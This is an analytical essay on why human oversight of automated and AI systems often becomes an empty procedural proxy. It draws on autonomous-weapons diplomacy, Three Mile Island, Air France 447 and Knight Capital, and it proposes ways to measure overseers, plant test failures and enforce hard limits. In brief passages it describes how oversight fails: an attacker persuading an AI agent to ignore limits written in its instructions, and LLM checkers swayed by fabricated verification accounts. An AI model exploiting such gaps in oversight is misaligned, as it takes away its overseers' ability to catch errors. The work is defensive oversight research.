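Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Delegates found it harder to agree on the human role, and in September 2025 they were still debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). However, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the draft.

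On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted a report by consensus. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting that the agreed elements require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and an understanding of a weapon's anticipated effects. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records states' differing reactions. Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control and complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental last-minute changes. China and Britain welcomed the report and wanted a new mandate that others could accept. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that neither control nor judgement requires constant,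 direct human control at every phase.

A state can therefore accept the agreed wording and still rely almost entirely on decisions made before launch. Russia's position would let every government decide whether its own arrangements count as control.

In October, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly for negotiations on rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, 2026). Before the convention's review conference in November, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

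The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker deal. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be binding, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Some observers now want talks outside the convention, where no single state could block a treaty, but the states that make the most advanced weapons could decline to join one.

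If binding negotiations begin, a Red Cross proposal would address part of the problem with making judgements in advance. The ICRC (2026), the international body of the Red Cross, recommended in August that a treaty ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict the rest to military objectives "by nature". A tank is a military objective by nature and remains one after a weapon is launched. A house that soldiers are using may become civilian again when they leave, and a weapon launched hours earlier might not detect the change. The restriction would make it safer to rely on the commander's earlier judgement about the target, but civilians could still come near the target after that judgement was made.

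## Why rules use procedures as proxies for control, and when the proxy fails

A person decided to fire the missile that destroyed the Tornado, doctors signed Cigna's refusals, and testers clicked "approve" on most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Each took the step that a rule or system required, but the step gave little protection against mistakes.

Such a step is a proxy, something easy to check that a rule uses in place of what its authors want to secure. Proxies are often reasonable. A licensing office can't measure a teenager's maturity, so it checks a date of birth, and a minimum driving age still keeps many immature drivers off the road. The argument that human oversight has become a poor proxy has five steps:

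1. Regulators cannot see control directly.
2. They can see whether someone took a required step.
3. When machines were slow and people did most of the work, anyone who took the step usually had control as well.
4. Autonomy changes how many decisions there are, how fast they come and what the person can know about them.
5. People can therefore go on taking the step after they have lost control.

### Whether the premises hold

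Control is hard to observe because it only shows when a machine makes an error, and good machines rarely make them. If a system makes one error in 10,000 decisions, an inspector who watches 2,000 decisions has about an 18 per cent chance of seeing one. On most visits, the inspector would not learn whether the reviewer catches errors. A regulator could observe control by planting errors, as Anthropic did, but this takes a lot of work.

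Procedural steps are much easier to observe than control, and software has made them easier still. Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, examined EU policy on automated legal decisions and noted that digital traces readily confirm that a person was in the loop and pressed the button. They don't show whether the person read anything first. Automation can therefore make a sign-off easier to verify but weaker as evidence of control.

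The historical premise is the weakest, because officials signed papers unread long before computers. A signed decision was good evidence that somebody had read the file in cases where the work required it, as when a benefits officer calculated a payment by hand. But Koulu points out that courts and agencies already settle routine cases with standard solutions that need no discretion, and warns against assuming that officials were free to use their judgement before automation. The argument works with the more modest premise that people once had to do some of the work to take a procedural step such as signing a decision, and now often don't.

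The effects of autonomy vary from case to case. Users of coding agents struggle mainly with the number of decisions, while the Patriot crew struggled mainly with speed. A manager who sees only the 20 applicants that software has picked lacks information about the other 380. Autonomy can also help the person, as when a robotaxi stops by itself and gives a remote assistant time to think.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that lawmakers tend to overlook these effects. It describes a "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A list from 1951 gave repetitive tasks to machines and improvisation to people. Lawmakers fall into the trap when they add a person to an automated system and expect the strengths of both. But automation also changes the person's job, often into watching for rare faults, which people do badly.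 *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (Xie and Cullen, 2025) adds that current regulations assume people can already oversee AI and provide no way to develop that ability.

A required step can remain after the control it stood for is gone, but this doesn't always happen. If someone regularly measured how many errors reviewers caught, the loss would be visible and the rule could change. A failed proxy stays in place when nobody measures the result or nobody has a reason to act on it.

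### How the step and the control come apart

Organisations concentrate on what inspectors check. In an invented example, half of all firms have effective oversight. A manager signs off each decision at 90 per cent of those firms and at 30 per cent of the others, so a firm with sign-offs has a 75 per cent chance of having effective oversight. The regulator notices this and makes sign-offs compulsory. Once every firm has them, that chance falls to 50 per cent. Oversight has not become worse at any firm, but sign-offs no longer help the inspector tell which firms have effective oversight.

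This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it as a target. An organisation may also damage what it is supposed to protect. For example, a company might discourage test drivers from taking over so that its disengagement reports look better.

A firm can comply without changing how it works. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt the formal structures outsiders expect, because these make them look legitimate, and then keep those structures separate from daily work. This need not be dishonest. Outsiders may want every decision reviewed while customers want an answer in a minute. A firm can satisfy both with a review procedure that rarely delays anything, so it has good reason not to examine the procedure too closely.

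An audit might expose the gap, but Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often examine an organisation's systems of control rather than the work itself. Such audits reassure managers and the public because somebody has checked. An auditor who confirms that a bank has a review policy, trained reviewers and complete logs could reassure them without looking at any loans. Power's criticism applies less to an auditor who repeats some of the reviews, since the PCAOB treats repetition as the strongest test.

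Courts can entrench a weak procedure by accepting it as evidence of compliance. Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws by creating anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures. Judges increasingly took these structures as signs of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), by Edelman and colleagues, analysed about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges became more deferential over time, and deferred most readily when they had to rule on things about an employer that they could not observe directly. Courts can't directly observe human oversight either. But they don't have to defer to a company's procedures, and in the Uber case the Amsterdam Court of Appeal asked what the reviewers had actually done.

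### A safety test that disabled the backup

The 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows how a safety procedure can defeat its own purpose. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how, two days before the accident, workers tested valves on the pipes that carried backup cooling water. The test was a proxy for having that water available in an emergency, but the workers left the valves closed and nobody noticed.

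On 28 March, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the main feedwater. The reactor shut down automatically and the backup system started, but its water could not get through. A relief valve had also stuck open, draining cooling water from the reactor. The control room's instruments misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

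It later emerged that plant managers had told workers to cut corners when testing the valves and documenting the tests, to save money. An official at the nuclear regulator considered valve maintenance overlooked and under-regulated across the industry. An inspector who counted completed tests would have added this one to the total, even though the plant now had one fewer working backup.

The closed valves were one of several causes, and the tests at other plants may well have kept backup systems working. The procedure failed as a proxy because a test can be recorded as complete while a valve is in the wrong position. An inspector could have found the closed valves by looking at them.

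### Oversight policy and the language of loops

Koulu argues that EU policy turned human control into a procedure. Policymakers wanted to protect people's rights from automated decisions, and a human overseer appealed to them because both engineers and legal institutions could easily accommodate one. The European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI gave examples such as a person approving a benefit refusal or pressing a stop button. But the policy did not specify how the person and the system had to interact to protect anyone. Koulu fears that oversight will become an "empty procedural shell" that helps justify automation without making it safer.

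Automation also moves decisions to the people who design the system. By the time an official reviews a case, a designer has already chosen which facts count and how much. The official can reject the result but has little say in those choices. Koulu suggests that turning officials into overseers may therefore contribute to their loss of discretion.

Koulu's article makes an argument about law and does not measure how well overseers perform. It predates the AI Act, whose Article 14 addresses part of the criticism by listing what overseers must be able to do.

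Wilson and colleagues make a related charge about how people describe AI systems. They call the practice "humanwashing", after greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. A company does this when it implies that its system is safe by saying there is a "human in the loop", without explaining what the human does.

The phrase "in the loop" can mislead because "loop" has two meanings. A colleague you keep in the loop receives information and normally doesn't have to act. In a control loop, a controller receives information from a machine's sensors and sends instructions back. Someone who hears that a person is in the loop may assume that the person can control the machine, when the company has only arranged to keep them informed.

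Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether the person helps train the system or takes part in its decisions. If the person takes part in decisions, they ask what effect the person has and whether any work supports that claim. If no effect is evident, they consider the claim probable humanwashing. That seems too quick, because the hospital's expert radiologist may catch nearly every error even though nobody has measured it. The charge is fairer against a company that advertises the protection than against one that has simply not tested it.

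### What the person is there to do

A rule can fail at one purpose and succeed at another. Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles that lawmakers might want a person in the loop to fill, and one person often fills several. The table adds to their list whether appointing a person is enough for each role.

| Role | What the person is for | Is it enough to have someone there? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixing errors and bias, or allowing for unusual circumstances | No |
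| Resilience | Taking over or stopping the system when it fails | No |
| Justificatory | Giving reasons for a decision | No, because the reasons may be invented afterwards |
| Dignitary | Showing respect for the person affected | Disputed |
| Accountability | Being answerable for the result | Formally, though it may be unfair |
| Stand-in | Showing that something has been done | Yes |
| Friction | Slowing the system down | Yes, if the step takes time |
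| "Warm body" | Preserving a job | Yes |
| Interface | Connecting the system with its users | No, since the person must be able to help them |

Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people now in the loop are mainly stand-ins. Lawmakers rarely state which role they intend the person to fill, which makes it impossible to judge whether the rule has worked. A company can defend a reviewer who catches no errors by pointing out that the reviewer is accountable, even if the public expected the reviewer to catch them.

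### Who takes the blame

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an accident despite having had limited control over the automated system involved. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's main cases is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that left Rio de Janeiro for Paris in 2009 with 228 people on board. The A330's computers normally override any pilot input that would make the wings lose lift, which is called a stall. About three hours and forty minutes into the flight, ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without a reliable reading, the autopilot disconnected and the computers switched to a mode that no longer prevented stalls.

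An alarm signalled the change, and another warned that the plane had left its planned altitude. One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled back on his control stick and raised the nose. A voice warned of a stall. The remedy is to point the nose down, but he kept trying to climb. The other pilot pushed forward on his own stick, but the sticks were not linked, so neither could feel what the other was doing.

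The wings should have met the air at an angle of about 3 degrees, and would stall at about 10. The angle eventually reached 41 degrees, so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The senior pilot had come back to the cockpit by then, but the crew did not recover from the stall. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, and everyone on board died.

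French investigators found several causes, including the design of the aircraft's feedback and the crew's training and responses. American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew the tubes could ice up on this model and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. The two junior pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbuses, where they spent more time monitoring than flying by hand.

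Under the American certification standard that Elish cites, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the human pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The standard tests the software, but not whether a startled crew can use that time. If the software meets the standard and the plane still crashes, only the pilot appears to have failed.

The pilots of Flight 447 made the fatal mistake, and Elish accepts that they should have had the knowledge and time to recover, so they had some control. She objects that the blame fell on them when designers, regulators and managers had also shaped what they could do. She also notes that automation has made flying much safer overall.

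Blame does not always fall on the operator. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed a computer error. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months tracing the fault to the manufacturer's software, and the technicians could not have known anything was wrong. Elish suggests that moral crumple zones are more likely right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated.

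This matters because an accident is one of the few times outsiders can learn that a procedure has failed. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. As Crootof and colleagues recount, steering control had passed between stations without the helmsmen realising, and the display showed which station was steering in very small type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system, although it later decided to replace the touchscreens with physical controls. If investigators look only at the operator's mistakes, managers may retrain the crew without fixing the system that misled them.

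*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also finds that many failures of human oversight are outside the person's control. It recommends that the law take into account how effective different oversight arrangements are when assigning responsibility, so that the person in the loop does not become a scapegoat.

### The case for procedure

Procedures can be worth having even if they catch few errors, partly because they create records and attach a name to each decision. According to Mondaq, documents create authority, assign responsibility and give an organisation a shared account of how it means to govern AI. Someone who loses a benefit can find out which official signed the decision and ask that official to explain it. Without a signature, the claimant may first have to prove that anyone was responsible.

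Procedures also give people a chance to be heard. Koulu explains that written reasons let a judge show the parties that their arguments received attention, even when the decision goes against them. The parties may care more about speaking their minds. Being heard can be valuable even when the official's first decision was correct, so a catch rate doesn't measure this benefit. But the hearing is also a formality unless the official can listen and change the outcome.

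A required step is easier to enforce than good judgement. A regulator can usually prove in a morning that a company had no reviewer, but proving that a reviewer was careless may take months. The rule also gives a court something specific to examine. Because Uber claimed that staff had looked into the drivers' cases, the drivers could challenge what the staff had done.

Some procedures catch more errors than their critics expect. Michigan used a program called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud, often without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found that 93 per cent of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

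An error rate of 44 per cent is terrible, but the reviewers may still have caught most of the machine's errors. Suppose that both groups of cases started with 93 false accusations and 7 true ones in every hundred. If reviewers kept all 7 true accusations, and 44 per cent of all the accusations they kept were false, then they kept only about 5 or 6 false ones and removed about 94 per cent of the false accusations. The two groups may well have differed from the start, so this is an illustration rather than an estimate. But it shows that a reviewer can catch most errors and still leave the public badly protected if the machine makes enough of them.

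These benefits justify a procedure only to people who know what it achieves. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more. A person in the loop may therefore make a decision more acceptable without making it better. That is a benefit if the decision is sound, but it gives someone harmed by a wrong decision less reason to appeal.

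### When firms write their own controls

Some laws require a firm to study its own risks, write a plan for managing them and keep records, but don't specify which controls to use. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer (2003) called this *Management-Based Regulation*. It suits industries where firms differ too much to follow one set of instructions and regulators find results hard to measure. Human oversight presents both problems, and California already takes this approach when it asks companies to describe how they will monitor driverless cars.

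Such rules have sometimes worked. Fourteen American states required or encouraged factories to plan how they would reduce toxic pollution. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) compared factories in these states with factories elsewhere, using data on about 31,000 plants. Factories subject to the planning rules cut their toxic releases more and were more likely to change their production to create less waste.

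Two features of the pollution programmes probably helped. Wasted chemicals cost money, so managers who found waste had a reason to reduce it. A separate federal law also required factories to report their releases each year, so outsiders could compare a factory's plan with its later releases. The factories supplied the figures themselves, which weakens the evidence.

Human oversight often lacks both features, because better review usually costs a firm more and many missed errors leave no trace. A robotaxi crash comes to light whether or not the company wants it to, so a regulator can compare the company's plan with its crash record. But a lender that wrongly refuses a good borrower never finds out that the loan would have been repaid. Planning rules are therefore likely to work better for failures that other people will notice. At Three Mile Island, managers controlled both the tests and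 the paperwork, and the mistake stayed hidden until the plant needed the water.

### Signs that a proxy has failed

An outsider can often spot a failed proxy without access to the machine. Each sign below may have an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the proxy has failed.

| Sign | Why it is worrying | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The number of decisions has multiplied, the staff has not, and no review is ever late | Reviewers may have stopped reading | The remaining cases are simpler |
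| Reviews take less time than reading the file would | Most cases get no judgement | An earlier check left only obvious cases |
| Reviewers overrule good and bad outputs equally often | The overrides do not depend on the case | There are too few cases to tell |
| The firm has a record of every review but none of an error caught or missed | Nobody has examined the results | The machine has not yet made an error |
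| A committee with the power to refuse a system hears about it after launch | Its approval cannot prevent anything | It was a single emergency |
| After an accident, managers discipline the operator and leave the system unchanged | Nobody has examined the design | The operator really was careless |

The table leaves out high approval rates, which don't prove carelessness by themselves, as with Claude Code's permission prompts.

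Regulators have begun to ask about more than whether a human reviewer is present. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) describes a checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, for judging whether human intervention can work in practice. Any such checklist should cover incentives, because Laux (2023) warns in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that overseers may have harmful incentives as well as too little competence.

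The time available for review is the easiest sign to check, because it takes only a few numbers. Suppose a company has ten reviewers who each work six hours a day, and together they must review 20,000 automated decisions daily. That leaves just under 11 seconds per decision. If a file takes two minutes to read, the team can read at most 1,800 files a day, or 9 per cent of the total. If errors are scattered at random and a reviewer has to read the file to find one, the catch rate cannot exceed 9 per cent, even if the reviewers log all 20,000 reviews as complete. The company could do better by sending reviewers the riskiest files first, but it would then rely on the program that picks them.

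## What an oversight rule needs in order to give assurance

Hiring enough people to read all 20,000 files would give reviewers time, but they could still miss most of the errors. A reviewer may lack the document that exposes a mistake, or a manager may send the decision out even after a reviewer finds the mistake. A rule meant to catch errors must also address these failures and give outsiders a way to find out about them.

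### Four conditions for an effective overseer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* proposes that, to reduce risk, an overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A rule can set requirements for each, and an inspector can look for signs that one is missing.

Overseers have causal power if they can change what the system does or what happens as a result. A rule could require that a stop command halt a machine within a stated distance, and that the company test this every month on a moving machine. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the overseer influence, such as a broken stop button or a right to object in an organisation that ignores objections by default. An inspector could check whether objections are ignored by tracing what happened after 50 of them. If the original decision went out unchanged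 in 45 cases and nobody gave a reason, the overseers have little power, whatever their formal authority.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, though not necessarily everything, to see the risk and choose an action that reduces it. A rule could require overseers to see the evidence in a case and record a first opinion before they see the system's answer. Otherwise the answer may influence what they notice, as risk scores do with judges. Forming an opinion first seems to reduce this effect somewhat, although people like systems less when they have to do this. To test for missing knowledge, a company could give past cases with known errors to two groups of equally skilled people, one with the complete file and one with the overseer's usual screen. If only the first group finds the errors, the screen leaves out something overseers need.

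Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who is asleep lacks it, and so does someone whose job is too dull for a normal person to stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles may be such a job. A rule should therefore limit the job, for example by capping shift length, instead of demanding alertness. If overseers catch far fewer known faults in the last hour of a shift than in the first, they are losing self-control as the shift goes on. Anthropic's testers showed a similar decline after many prompts.

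Finally, overseers must want to reduce the risk. A law can't easily demand a motive, but it can remove some incentives to let errors through. For example, a recruitment manager may have to invite only the strongest candidates and also correct unfair rejections by the software. These duties conflict if the only way to correct a rejection is to invite somebody the software ranked lower. Having to justify every override in writing can also discourage corrections. A rule could give the two duties to different people and make an override as easy as an approval. If overseers find errors in an anonymous exercise but let similar ones through at work, they are probably able to object but lack a good enough reason to.

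Even conscientious experts can find oversight discouraging. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants with backgrounds in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as concentrating on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, but that leaves the hard answers to the machine.

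Sterz and colleagues claim that an overseer is effective "if and only if" all four conditions hold. This is partly true by definition, so it is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. They define epistemic access as *sufficient* knowledge, so whenever an attentive, powerful and willing overseer misses an error, we can conclude that their knowledge wasn't sufficient. Sterz and colleagues leave the terms vague on purpose, because a factory robot and an admissions program need different kinds of oversight. They also don't try to settle how effective oversight must be. The conditions help an inspector work out why oversight is failing, but they don't provide the share of errors an overseer will catch.

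### What the Dagstuhl framework adds

The framework by Gaube and colleagues covers both the individual overseer and the surrounding organisation, and separates oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. It came out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. Two of its contributors, Kevin Baum and Markus Langer, had also worked on the four conditions.

In a hospital that uses AI to find bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist provides real-time oversight by correcting one patient's report. Systemic oversight involves looking for patterns across many patients, and may lead a developer to retrain the system. A compliance officer can require retraining if the hospital is failing to meet its legal or contractual duties.

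The systemic layer can find problems that no individual would notice. Suppose the software used to miss 2 per cent of bleeds and now misses 4 per cent. A radiologist who sees ten bleeds a month would go from an average of one miss every five months to one every two and a half, too small a difference to notice. A group of hospitals that sees 1,000 bleeds a month would go from about 20 misses a month to about 40. But the hospitals can count the misses only if somebody later finds out which patients had bleeds.

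Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for describing an oversight arrangement. It covers the overseers' skills and authority, how often they monitor, how their tools might fail and how they pass problems on. The researchers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that two people shared the oversight and that each might leave a problem to the other.

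For evaluation, the framework judges oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. EDPS (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, similarly expects effective oversight to have a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Gaube and colleagues distinguish three goals, each more demanding than the last, and a rule should specify which one it means because each needs a different test:

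| Goal | A suitable test |
|---|---|
| Handover: the person takes over when the system fails | Fail the system without warning in a simulator and time the recovery |
| Error detection: the person finds and corrects bad outputs | Insert known errors and count how many the person corrects |
| Synergy: the person and the system together outperform either alone | Give the same cases to the person, the system and the pair |

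Gaube and colleagues call their conditions preconditions and don't claim that they are sufficient. They accept that human oversight can't deal with every risk, and warn that having overseers in place doesn't guarantee less risk and may create an illusion of control. The template isn't sufficient either, because a company could fill in every box accurately and still not know how many errors its overseers stop.

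### Measuring an overseer

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose measuring overseers with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from its background. Objecting to a faulty output is a hit, and objecting to a sound one is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs the overseer objects to. It equals the catch rate only if every objection prevents the harm.

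The theory separates two qualities that a single accuracy score mixes together. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell faulty outputs from sound ones. The criterion is how much evidence of a fault the overseer needs before objecting. The standard formulas are:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.8) is about 0.84. A higher *d′* means greater sensitivity, and a lower *c* means the overseer objects more readily.

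Suppose three reviewers each check the same 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are faulty.

| Reviewer | Faulty outputs stopped (of 20) | Sound outputs stopped (of 980) | Override rate | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 196 | 21.2% | 1.7 |
| B | 10 | 45 | 5.5% | 1.7 |
| C | 1 | 54 | 5.5% | About 0 |

B and C have the same override rate, but B catches ten times as many faults. C does no better than someone who objects at random. A and B are equally good at recognising faults, and A catches more only by objecting more readily.

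A company therefore can't interpret a low override rate or a high approval rate without knowing which outputs were faulty.

Telling B to be more suspicious could make B perform like A, who stops six more faulty outputs and 151 more sound ones, or about 25 extra false alarms for each extra fault stopped. That trade-off might be worthwhile if a fault could kill somebody and a false alarm wastes a minute, but probably not if each false alarm delays someone's benefit payment. Better training or information could instead raise B's sensitivity, so that B stops more faults without more false alarms.

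The best criterion also depends on how accurate the machine is compared with the person. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people taking AI advice and suggests a neutral attitude when the two are about equally accurate. Accepting the advice more readily helps when the AI is more accurate but can do harm when the person is.

Automated checks need the same two measurements. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked five language models to check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's criteria. Customer reviews that exposed the error were always available, and the models rejected over 99 per cent of the bad recommendations. Some recommendations came with an account of the checks the recommending model had supposedly made. As these accounts became more detailed, the most susceptible model's rejection rate for good recommendations rose from 58 to 96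 per cent.

A rule that set only a minimum hit rate would have passed that model, even though it rejected nearly everything. The study used only 19 tasks, and two of the five models barely changed. But its result shows why a rule that sets a minimum hit rate should also set a maximum false-alarm rate.

These measurements work only where people can agree on which outputs are faulty. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions, and no system can satisfy all of them. The rule must specify which definition applies before flagging an unfair decision can count as a hit.

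### Planting known failures

Airports already test their overseers in this way. Baggage screeners have only seconds to decide from an X-ray whether a bag needs a further search. Real bombs are so rare that a screener could work for years without encountering one. A system called threat image projection occasionally inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, or shows a stored X-ray of a whole bag that contains one.

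Many countries require threat image projection, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports, EU rules also require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. Britain's Department for Transport publishes a list of approved images in *Threat image projection library software*.

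*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets the technical requirements. In the version in force in January 2020, the system must give no hint that a false image is coming. Afterwards, a message tells the screener whether they found it. Screeners log in individually, and the system must be able to store each person's results for at least 12 months. National authorities must regularly check that the images are realistic and up to date.

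The system measures hits better than false alarms. If a screener flags a bag without a projected image, the bag may contain a real weapon, so someone has to search it to find out whether the flag was a false alarm. Two screeners with the same hit rate could send very different numbers of harmless bags to be searched, and an airport would need both the test results and the search records to tell them apart.

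Riz à Porta and colleagues found an average hit rate of 88 per cent at one European airport. They then asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the airport's test images, and about 34 per cent looked wrong in some way. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object or was in a place where no terrorist would hide it. The problem affected 8 per cent of the images in which the machine had projected the weapon onto a bag, and was much more common when it had used loose belongings in a tray.

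Screeners who learn to spot odd-looking images will score better on the test than they would against real weapons. Even if they caught all the odd images for that reason, they would still have to catch about 82 per cent of the others to reach 88 per cent overall. So the flaw could exaggerate the result but wouldn't explain most of it. The more serious doubt is whether the realistic images resemble the weapons an intelligent attacker would choose.

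Studies of rare targets suggest another reason to plant failures. As in the experiment with rows of disks, people miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They also declare images clear more quickly. *XRIndex* notes that rarity seems to make people less willing to report a target, rather than less able to tell targets from other objects. Eye-tracking studies also find that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, so they may never look at the target. Doctors who screen for breast cancer face the same problem, because only three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America are likely to have the disease, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

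Planted images make threats seem more common and give screeners regular feedback, so the test may improve the performance it measures. If an airport stopped testing because its scores were high, its screeners might get worse, and it would no longer have the scores to detect the decline. Any guarantee based on such scores should therefore list continued testing as a condition.

Other organisations could copy the method if they can keep the planted failures harmless. A benefits agency could add invented claims with known errors to its officials' work, as long as no real payment depended on them. A robotaxi company could show its remote staff a simulated emergency. Overseers would have to deal with these cases during ordinary work, without knowing which were tests.

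### Protection that does not depend on attention

A limit enforced outside the supervised system protects people even if the overseer isn't paying attention. Suppose a company gives an AI agent a payment card, and the bank refuses to let the card spend more than €500 a day. The company can't lose more than €500 a day through that card, however badly the agent behaves. If the limit exists only in the agent's instructions, the agent might misread it, or an attacker might persuade the agent to ignore it. The company also needs a monthly limit, since spending €500 a day for 30 days would cost it €15,000.

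An oversight rule should also require a safe state that the machine enters by itself when it loses contact, because a stop command can't reach it over a failed link. Engineers can design the machine to keep going only while it receives a regular signal. For example, a warehouse robot might expect a signal every half-second and stop if it receives none for a second and a half. At 1.5 metres per second, it would travel about 2.25 metres after the last signal before it began to brake. Inspectors can test this by cutting the link. They also need to check that the chosen state is safe wherever the machine might enter it.

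A fixed alert time also helps, because "promptly" doesn't give the engineer a limit to design for. The alert, the person's decision and the intervention must all fit within the intervention window. Suppose a pump suffers permanent damage 90 seconds after it starts to overheat. If the operator needs 60 seconds to respond and the valve takes 20 seconds to close, the alert must arrive within 10 seconds.

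EU rules on algorithmic trading combine several of these protections. They cover investment firms whose programs decide when to trade, at what price or in what quantity, with little or no human involvement. Such programs can send orders too fast for anyone to approve each one, so Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, requires both human monitoring and automatic limits.

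Before an order reaches the market, the firm's controls must block or cancel it if its price is outside set bounds or it is too large. Another control switches a strategy off after a set number of repetitions, and the strategy stays off until a designated employee turns it back on.

While the programs are trading, both the trader in charge and a risk-control function that does not report to that trader must monitor them in real time. The firm's systems must generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. The firm must also be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it is connected to.

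These requirements match the four conditions quite well. Cancellation provides causal power, and the alerts provide some of the necessary knowledge. The independent monitor matters because a trader may be reluctant to stop a program that has been making money. The automatic limits still apply if everyone's attention lapses.

The rules still leave gaps. After an alert, the firm must be ready to act "as soon as possible", which sets no time limit. Cancelling unexecuted orders doesn't undo completed trades. Firms also choose many of their own limits, so a firm could comply with a limit too generous to protect it.

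Suppose a faulty program buys €20,000 of shares every second. The alert arrives after five seconds, and the trader needs another 55 seconds to understand it and cancel the orders. By then the firm has bought €1.2 million of shares. An automatic limit of €200,000 would stop the program after ten seconds, without any action by the trader.

In 2012 the American firm Knight Capital had a $2 million limit on one of its accounts, but no automatic control enforced it. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, faulty software sent millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes. The resulting trades increased the account's positions to about $6.65 billion and cost Knight more than $460 million. At the positions' average rate of growth, an automatic block would have acted within about a second.

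Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. The firm had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived. A rule about alert times should therefore also require the alert to reach someone who has to act on it.

### How much a sample can prove

Companies often review a sample of what a system has done. Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and a reviewer reads 500 chosen at random. The reviewer has about a 39 per cent chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of seeing at least one harmful action. If the reviewer recognises 60 per cent of those they see, the chance of identifying at least one falls to about 26 per cent.

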